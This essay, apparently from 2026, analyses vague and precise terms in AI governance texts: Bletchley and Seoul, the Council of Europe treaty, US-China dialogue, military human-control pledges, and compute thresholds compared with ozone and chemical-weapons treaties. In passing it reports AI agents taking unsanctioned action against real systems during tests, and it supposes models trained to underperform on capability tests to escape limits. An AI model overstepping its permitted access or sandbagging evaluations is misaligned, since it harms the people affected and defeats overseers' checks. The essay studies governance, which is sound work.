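Suppose the best model in November 2023 scored 50 on a test of general ability, and three years later the best model scores 90 while a free model that runs on a laptop scores 55. If "today" means November 2023, the laptop model counts as frontier AI, and eventually almost every model will. If "today" moves forward with time, the laptop model does not count, although it can do everything that worried the governments in 2023.

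The wording slightly favours the fixed date. A later model can "exceed" the best models of 2023, but it can exceed the best models of its own day only when it has just overtaken them. The purpose favours the moving date, since governments wanted to concentrate on the few most capable systems. The presumption from the San Juan River case that the meaning of generic terms evolves is harder to apply to a phrase containing "today's".

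The declaration's signatories resolved to identify shared risks and build national policies, while recognizing that their approaches might differ. A government can do that without knowing exactly which models are at the frontier, so the uncertainty matters little within the declaration itself. The declaration is a political statement with no procedure for amendment, and later summits have issued new texts instead of revising it. The uncertainty causes difficulty when other texts use the phrase and attach duties to it.

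A few days before Bletchley, the G7 countries used a similar formula in their Hiroshima Process, which covers "the most advanced AI systems". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability. The paper treats frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. Including "near" is sensible, because a strict reading of "match or exceed" would leave out the second-best model in the world.

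In practice, safety institutes and companies decide which models are at the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute chooses which models to test, but needs the developers' cooperation to test them before release. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that there can be no meaningful global coordination while private firms hold the data on what models can do. To show that a model is at the frontier, a government would often need evidence from the company that built it.

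### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The text repeats the Bletchley description of frontier AI but drops the word "today's", so it is more natural to read the standard as rising when better models are released. On that reading, a company could fall outside its own promise without changing its model, because a rival had released a better one.

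Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also promised to keep developing or deploying the model only if it assessed that the remaining risks were below those thresholds. In the extreme case, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last promise is strict once the threshold is set, but the company chooses the threshold, tests the model against it and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. The company is supposed to seek "input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but they have no veto. Cod-fishing states would be making a similar promise if each agreed to announce a quota and stay within it, with no limit on its size.

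The companies' choices have differed widely. OpenAI's 2025 framework counted a harm as severe if it meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Senate Bill 53, a California law from the same year, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the California law, but would not be severe under OpenAI's framework unless the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

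Governments meant to narrow this range. Ministers at Seoul said they would work on shared thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the Paris summit produced none, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its closing statement.

The Seoul text does contain one real rule. Companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and it was easy to check whether they had. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, and a watchdog group pointed this out almost at once.

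In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing full information about its safety tests. The signatories had promised to report publicly on what their models could do, but the text did not specify when. Google had described the March version as experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had authority to decide whether they applied to an experimental version.

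Linos and Pegram found a similar pattern in human rights institutions, where governments paid most attention to the parts of a standard that critics could easily check. The commitments remain voluntary, although California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so the state's attorney general can at least ask whether a company has followed its own policy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but the provision for a written framework is in a voluntary code of practice.

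### Private companies in the Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it. Its main gap is in whose conduct it covers rather than in how it defines an "artificial intelligence system", since its definition is close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

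Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them, or by "taking other appropriate measures". Each party must declare which it has chosen, and can change its declaration at any time.

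During the negotiations, the United States and some other countries wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector, while the EU wanted companies included. Article 3 let both sides sign. Its first option has reasonably definite content, but its second is an open standard. Because private companies build nearly all the most capable models, the second option covers the conduct that most people had in mind when they asked for a treaty.

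Suppose one country applies the whole convention to its software companies, while a neighbour declares that its consumer law and a voluntary code are "other appropriate measures". The neighbour has probably complied, or at least it would be hard to prove that it hasn't. A conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret the text, but the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so each state largely decides for itself whether it has complied.

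The duty to make a declaration is still useful because it forces each government to state publicly which reading it has adopted, which the parties to Resolution 242 never had to do. Parliaments and campaigners can then compare the declarations. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

The treaty enters into force after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council. Britain, the EU and, under President Biden, the United States have signed it, but a signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations. Support outside Europe is uneven. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

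### Super intelligence in Washington, AI in Beijing

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed on the form of the talks, and each government published its own account. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

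| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two accounts are so similar that the officials evidently worked from a common text and changed the name. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list has eight points, including the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta, but no agreement about a name. The Chinese original, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout.

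When asked about the U.S. choice of term for artificial intelligence, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This polite reply can pass for acceptance, but it does not express agreement. The same is true of the 1972 wording in which the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan.

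For now the difference is mostly a matter of wording, because the US government uses "super intelligence" to mean the same technology as "artificial intelligence", including simple tools such as spam filters. Trump objects that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an order to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. A reader who knows only that meaning would think the September text was about future machines and had no bearing on a chatbot that leaks medical records. Conversely, if the two countries later agreed to forbid "super intelligence" without certain safeguards, the American meaning could extend that rule to every AI product on sale. The Vienna rules allow a word to have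 a special meaning only if both parties intended it, and China has avoided adopting the American one.

"Incident" is a more serious gap because the word determines when either side should call the other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The fact sheet does not repeat that limit.

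Plausible test cases already exist. Schwab and colleagues describe accounts published in July 2026 of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. If an agent being tested in California broke into a company's network in Shanghai and did no damage, the US government might see a laboratory mishap and the Chinese government a cyberattack.

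The two governments could have borrowed better wording. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident "involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" that could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording leaves room for judgement, but an officer on duty could apply it. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident covers death or serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It would exclude the break-in in Shanghai, which harmed nothing, so the two governments would need to decide whether near misses count.

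A loose trigger has some advantages in an emergency channel. A government might hesitate to call if calling meant admitting that a defined threshold had been crossed, and an unnecessary call does little harm. But a loose trigger works only if both governments call when in doubt. The agreement doesn't require either government to use the channel at all, so neither could accuse the other of breaking it by staying silent.

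### "Minimum guardrails" and a human "involved"

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance applies this remark to superintelligence in its summary but to the word "minimum" in the article itself, so it is unclear which of the two they left undefined. They probably defined neither. Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation to control and suppress the technology, which suggests he took "minimum" seriously.

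The other result concerned military AI. The evidence for it is an interview that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope.

China's account also differs. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi calls on the two countries to prevent the risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. The sentence does not mention armed forces or guardrails, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own appeal, not as something the two men agreed.

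| Wording | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, first version | Humans "always be involved" | "any military decisions" that the technology makes |
| Bessent, second version | No autonomy for the technology | "major military actions" |
| Bessent, third version | "a human being involved" | Launching a "major military operation" |
| Xi | Human control | AI in general |

Suppose a ship's software detects an incoming missile and fires an interceptor before anyone has time to approve. Bessent's first version forbids this because it is a military decision made without a human. The third version allows it because shooting down one missile does not launch a major operation. Under Xi's version, the answer depends on whether a captain who switched the system on that morning counts as controlling it. Navies have relied on such automatic defences for decades, so neither government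 probably meant the first version.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves forty targets in a minute from a software-generated list is involved in each attack, but may not know whether any of the targets is a tank. Delegates at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had already spent years discussing this kind of difference.

Biden and Xi made a more exact promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance from the two countries' talks on AI. The promise covers one decision that everyone can identify, and both governments published it in similar words. It still leaves open how far software may shape the advice a president receives. But a state that let a machine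 launch its nuclear missiles would clearly have broken it, while it is hard to name a military act that would clearly break every version Bessent gave of the 2026 promise.

Neither government has explained how the new pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Each army will therefore apply its own reading. The United States has also made clear that it does not want anyone else to interpret the pledge. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

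### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

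The terms in AI commitments so far name topics without settling the details. "Independent" is the most important one to define. It could mean that a government laboratory carries out a check, or that the developer pays an outside firm to do it. Far more companies would be satisfied with the second meaning. "Disclosure" doesn't specify who must be told about a risk or how soon.

The drafters will be under pressure to use loose wording because the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. Stan reports that Washington has also asked the group not to govern AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. If they do, the drafters will have no British statute to borrow definitions from, and the governments that host the leading developers will have the most influence over what the terms come to mean.

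### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

National law could fill some of these gaps. Schwab and colleagues examined how far it does so in twenty jurisdictions that matter for AI but host no frontier developer, including Britain, France, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Five researchers read the laws, guidance and strategies in force or published by 30 July 2026, and sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents.

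The coverage is broad, since sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions are in guidance and strategy documents, where, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "precision carries the least consequence".

However, a law can clearly cover something without naming it. A statute against cloning a person's voice to commit fraud applies to a general-purpose model as much as to a specialized one, just as the UN Charter's rules on force apply to missiles. Schwab and colleagues counted such laws if their text extended to AI-generated material. The missing definition matters when a law is meant to place a duty on a model's developer, who then needs to know whether the law covers that model.

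Most of these jurisdictions have avoided that problem by not imposing the duty. Outside the EU, none of them has a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. The jurisdictions' prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Four in five of the bodies responsible for AI received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed as a category, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find. When someone has to decide what a vague term means, it will often be a data protection office or a banking supervisor, which will interpret the term based on its existing work.

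A definition does not guarantee precision, either. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Both phrases have borderline cases. But the European Commission can issue guidelines on them, and courts can review its decisions, so the terms may become more precise over time, as the EEC's competition articles did. The Act also presumes that models trained with more than a set amount of computing power carry systemic risk.

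The study is a working draft that leaves out defence and national security, and the researchers used AI models to help extract much of the data. Because it covers domestic texts, it cannot show what states meant by the words in their international ones. It suggests that many of these governments would have no binding definition of their own to start from if they tried to turn "frontier AI" or "serious incident" into a joint rule. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can still close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

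### Is it too early for precise terms?

The best argument for vagueness at this stage is that it got the texts signed. The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, but they probably would not have accepted a list of covered models, since each would have asked how many were its own. The Council of Europe's convention would probably have lost either the United States or the EU's support if Article 3 had been clear about companies.

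The science is also unsettled. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol knew the chemical formula of each substance they were limiting, and factories already recorded the quantities in tonnes. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is. Developers and institutes still disagree about which tests predict harm outside the laboratory, so a numerical limit on capability written in 2023 would have rested mostly on guesswork. Cardozo warned, in the context of railway crossings, against rules that do not grow out of established practice, and his warning applies at least as well to AI.

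But a promise that nobody can be shown to have broken puts little pressure on anyone. A state or company gets no credit for complying with it and runs no risk by being careless. Vagueness also hides disagreement. Signing the Bletchley Declaration revealed almost nothing about which models a government would be willing to restrict, much as accepting Resolution 242 revealed little about which borders a government would accept.

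Delay also favours looser readings of the terms. The Antarctic Treaty left territorial claims unresolved but stopped anyone from improving a claim in the meantime. None of the AI texts has a comparable rule. Developers keep building more capable models while the meaning of "intolerable" stays undecided, and every product that reaches the market makes a strict reading harder to adopt.

Unsettled science is a good reason to leave capability limits open, but it does not explain most of the other gaps. Drafters do not need a theory of intelligence to specify that a company must publish its test results before it releases a model publicly, or that China and the United States will each report any AI agent that enters the other's networks without permission. Those terms are vague because governments and companies preferred them that way, or because nobody took the time to make them precise.

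Drafters can also be precise about who decides while leaving the substance open. The Montreal Protocol never defined "essential" uses of CFCs, but it let the parties decide as a group which uses qualified. The Seoul commitments could have given the safety institutes a similar role, for instance by requiring each company to submit its thresholds to an institute for review and publish the institute's reply. Even without a veto, the institutes would have had some influence, because a company that ignored a published objection would have had to explain itself.

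## Can a precise limit keep up with a changing technology?

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The limit stayed precise through both changes because the drafters had included a quick way to revise it.

### Adjusting the ozone treaty

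The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes how much of a listed substance countries may produce or consume, and by when. Proposals must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

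According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the 1992 adjustments bound all parties from September 1993. The parties adopted the next set on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect about eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

Governments rarely let a majority bind them like this. They could accept it here because the power covers only substances already in the treaty's annexes. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

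That distinction mattered when manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The annexes did not list HFCs, so the parties could not restrict them by adjustment and needed an amendment. They adopted one at Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not join until October 2022. Under the protocol, the parties can therefore tighten a limit that proves too high much faster than they can control a new substance that the annexes don't mention.

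### Nerve agents that were on no list

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention instead covers new substances by defining chemical weapons according to their purpose. Under Article II, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that use. Chlorine, which waterworks use in large quantities, is on none of the convention's lists, but it is a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops it on a town.

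The convention also has schedules, which list the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the convention's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The entries are extremely precise. Many give a registry number, and some describe a family of molecules, for instance with carbon chains of up to ten atoms. A molecule with an eleven-atom chain would fall outside that family, but the convention would still ban its use as a weapon.

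In March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent of the Novichok type against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. A second exposure, in June, killed a woman in nearby Amesbury. The OPCW's analysts found that the chemical was on no schedule. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records what followed:

- On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals.
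- In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the change. It would have passed without a vote if nobody had objected within 90 days, but one state did.
- On 27 November 2019 the annual conference of all the parties adopted it.

The listing took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the proposal and 27 months after the attack. The conference also adopted a Russian proposal at the same session, and OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) notes that the conference adopted both by consensus. These were the first additions to the list since the convention took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World.

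The Salisbury attack was already illegal, because the convention's general ban did not depend on its list of chemicals. But for those 27 months, the convention lacked routine declaration and inspection of these chemicals. The revision procedure only partly explains the gap. A Soviet chemist had published structures for Novichok agents in 2008, and governments had left them off the schedules, reportedly for fear of drawing attention to them.

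### Compute thresholds in laws and drafts

Lawmakers can't define an AI model by a molecular formula, as they can a chemical, so most have chosen to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Text | Training compute above | Consequence |
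|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk" |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The EU's threshold is the most flexible of those in force. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The American figure has not changed since President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order, and two state laws still use it although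 the order is no longer in force.

Draft international agreements go further and would ban training above a limit, but the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. They range from 10²⁴ FLOP to the 10²⁷ that the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be ten times over the strictest limit but too small to count as a frontier model under California law.

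*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest ban. It aims to stop superintelligence, defined broadly as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Inspectors could not check a data centre for that, so the working limits are numerical. The limit of 10²⁴ training operations is low enough to forbid training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10²⁴, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they prefer to err on the low side.

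The parties could change the numbers during the negotiations or after the agreement took effect. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions under an executive council, which would start with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues keep the council small partly so that few governments have to agree to each change.

This looks like the chemical weapons model, which puts a broad definition behind an exact limit, but the broad definition is less useful here. A nerve agent on a door handle is plainly a weapon whether or not it is on a list, but a training run that might lead to superintelligence looks much like one that produces a better coding assistant. The people in charge of the run may sincerely intend to build the assistant. By the time a system plainly met the definition, it would be too late to enforce the agreement, so the numbers have to be roughly right from the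 start.

### How a threshold ages

Compute limits will not stay right for long, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability equals *k* times the natural logarithm of its training compute, plus a term *b* for the quality of its algorithms and data.

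To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6, so each year a developer needs about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

The table shows what this does to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, with the ends of Ho and colleagues' range for comparison.

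| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. On the central estimate, a developer three years later could achieve the same performance with less than 0.5% of that computation.

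The range is wide mainly because the three LLaMA generations gave different values of *k*. Ho and colleagues distrust the value that produced the highest figures, so fiftyfold is probably too fast. No progress at all is also hard to believe, given how much small models have improved. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. They assumed it does, so the later columns are the least reliable.

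As the technology changes, a fixed compute threshold can leave capable models outside the law. California requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, but the law doesn't count a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. The EU's threshold is lower and would still cover such a model if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

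Outsiders may also not know which models cross a threshold, even a precise one. When Scher and colleagues charted the training compute of notable models, they had confident estimates for only some, because developers hold the records and publish so little.

### Which way should the number move?

Whether an ageing threshold should come down depends on what it is for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes two effects of falling costs: more actors can reach a given level of performance, and those with the most compute can reach a higher level than before.

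Lawmakers who want to catch a fixed danger, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, should follow the access effect and lower the limit. With sixfold progress a year, a limit of 10²⁵ would fall to 2.8 × 10²³ after two years. If they want to catch only the few most advanced models, they should raise the limit as those models use more compute. Compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, grows four to five times a year, according to an essay by writers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the limit would rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years, roughly 600 to 900 times the limit for a fixed danger.

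Governments have not chosen between these aims. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous in the same way, and replacing it with a number only hides the choice until someone has to update the number. A higher threshold would also miss even the most advanced models if better algorithms let a developer advance the frontier without crossing the existing threshold.

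### Compute that nobody counts

Updating the number may not be enough. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Several newer methods have weakened that link.

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through problems in steps. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A law that only adds up operations would treat the two models as almost identical.

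Another is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, never releases it, and instead releases a student distilled with 3 per cent of that compute. If the law counts only the student's own training, the student's total is 6 × 10²³ operations, far below every threshold now in force. To address this problem, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

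Companies also use compute to generate training data and to run separate models that grade the answers of the model being trained. The EU counts the compute used to generate data, but Biden's order did not. A finished model also becomes more capable when a developer gives it a web browser or a coding environment, which takes no training compute.

This resembles the ozone treaty's trouble with HFCs more than its success with CFCs, because developers are adopting methods that the original measure was not designed for. The Montreal Protocol does offer a partial remedy, since it weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer and lets the parties revise the weights by adjustment. An AI agreement could similarly count an operation of reasoning training as several operations of pre-training. But while chemists could measure how much ozone a CFC destroys, researchers have a poor understanding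 of what each use of compute contributes, according to the essay, and understand even less about how the uses interact.

### How long revision takes

Even if governments could agree on the right number, they would still need time to adopt it, and the technology would change in the meantime. The last column below applies the sixfold estimate to the time some real revisions took.

| Revision | Period | Months | Fall in compute needed |
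|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment of 1995 | Deadline for proposals to entry into force | 14 | 8-fold |
| Listing of Novichok agents | Proposal to entry into force | 20 | 19-fold |
| EU AI Act's compute threshold | Political agreement to first duties | 20 | 19-fold |
| Kigali amendment on HFCs | Adoption to entry into force | 26 | About 50-fold |

Even the fastest of these would produce a limit about eight times too high for its original purpose. The comparison is a little unfair to the treaties, because much of the delay was deliberate, to give factories notice before they changed their processes. An AI agreement could have a shorter notice period, and a council of two governments could in principle decide in a week. The agreement would also need a rule for a training run that was legal when it started but is over the new limit halfway through.

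The drafters could instead write the decline into the text, as the Montreal Protocol did with its falling percentages. The limit might drop to a sixth of its level each January unless the parties voted otherwise. This would avoid the yearly redrafting that makes rules so expensive on Kaplow's account, and it would put the burden on states that wanted a looser limit. But the Montreal percentages described what the parties had decided to do, while this formula would forecast what engineers will discover. If the true rate were threefold a year, the limit would be four times too strict after two years, and if it were twentyfold, eleven times too loose.

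Another problem with a falling limit is that inspectors eventually can no longer find violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect monitoring of known facilities and tracking of new chips to hold up fairly well as the limit falls, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Finding hidden facilities is the weak point. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public search, which looked only for large sites, located the facilities that house just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

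If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. A hidden site with 100 chips would need less than four months. Satellites alone could not police Scher and colleagues' ban, so the draft also relies on tracking chips.

That draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. At the same speed, 16 chips would initially need about two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the same capability would take only 2.8 × 10²² operations, which the 16 chips could perform in about three weeks. The run would be illegal without approval because it would exceed 10²² operations, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing it.

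The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research would let developers train more capable models within the same compute limit. The exact limit on compute therefore stays useful only if a much vaguer limit on research succeeds.

### Alternatives to counting operations

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why a better measure is hard to find. The paper is about when states should relax a limit on compute. A good condition for relaxing it would be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has passed, and verifiable, so that nobody could dispute whether the parties had met it. Finke observes that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. An expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has passed, while progress in AI safety research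 is more relevant but harder to establish.

Finke applies this only to the conditions for relaxing a limit, but it fits the limits themselves at least as well. It also raises a problem for Finke's own recommendation, a five-year agreement during which a new organization works out the conditions. If progress is sixfold a year, a constant limit of 10²⁴ would allow after five years what had taken 7.8 × 10²⁷ at the start, nearly eight times Aguirre's much looser cap. A limit that stayed the same on paper would therefore loosen in practice before anyone had agreed to loosen it, though restrictions on research and the shortage of compute for experiments might slow this.

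The most accurate alternative would be to limit capability directly. Ho and colleagues' scale gives each model a score, such as 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and a treaty could forbid anything above a chosen score. But a developer learns the score only after training the model, which is too late for a ban on training. The scale also reduces many skills to one number. Claude models do better at coding than their overall scores predict and worse on a test that involves images, so a model with one dangerous skill could stay under the limit if its other skills were weak. The score also depends on the choice of tests. Splitting one test into two doubles its subject's weight, which negotiators could exploit.

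A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that determine whether a limit applies. Finke considers limits based on specific abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks, and concludes that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate evasion.

An index would be more useful for correcting a compute limit than for replacing it. Each year a technical body could estimate the least compute that had been enough to match a reference model, and reset the limit accordingly. Its estimates would be rough, but unlike an automatic formula, they would be based on existing models.

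**The developer's size** is easier to verify. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors already check revenue, and better algorithms do not make the threshold outdated. Epoch AI points out that regulating organizations also avoids arguments about which operations count. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could build a very capable model without reaching that threshold. A test based on research spending would cover that company but miss a small team that distilled a rival's model. In agreements between states, both tests could also miss military laboratories, which have no revenue and may have secret budgets.

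**A list kept by an agency** would resemble the chemical schedules. The EU has the beginnings of one, since the Commission can designate individual models. With a list, each developer knows exactly where it stands, and the agency can weigh any evidence it likes before adding a name. But the agency can't list a model it doesn't know about, and companies use their newest models internally before announcing them. A developer can also retrain a listed model and release it under another name, whereas a listed chemical such as sarin doesn't change. A listing would therefore have to cover a model's descendants, much as the schedules cover families of chemicals. In an international body, governments would probably resist the listing of their own companies' products, and a delay of twenty months would be longer than most models stay at the frontier.

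A more recent idea is to limit what companies use their compute for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how much compute goes into making AI more capable and how much goes into other work, such as serving customers. They count as "capabilities" any compute that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The central cases are experiments on algorithms, preparing data and training stronger models. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

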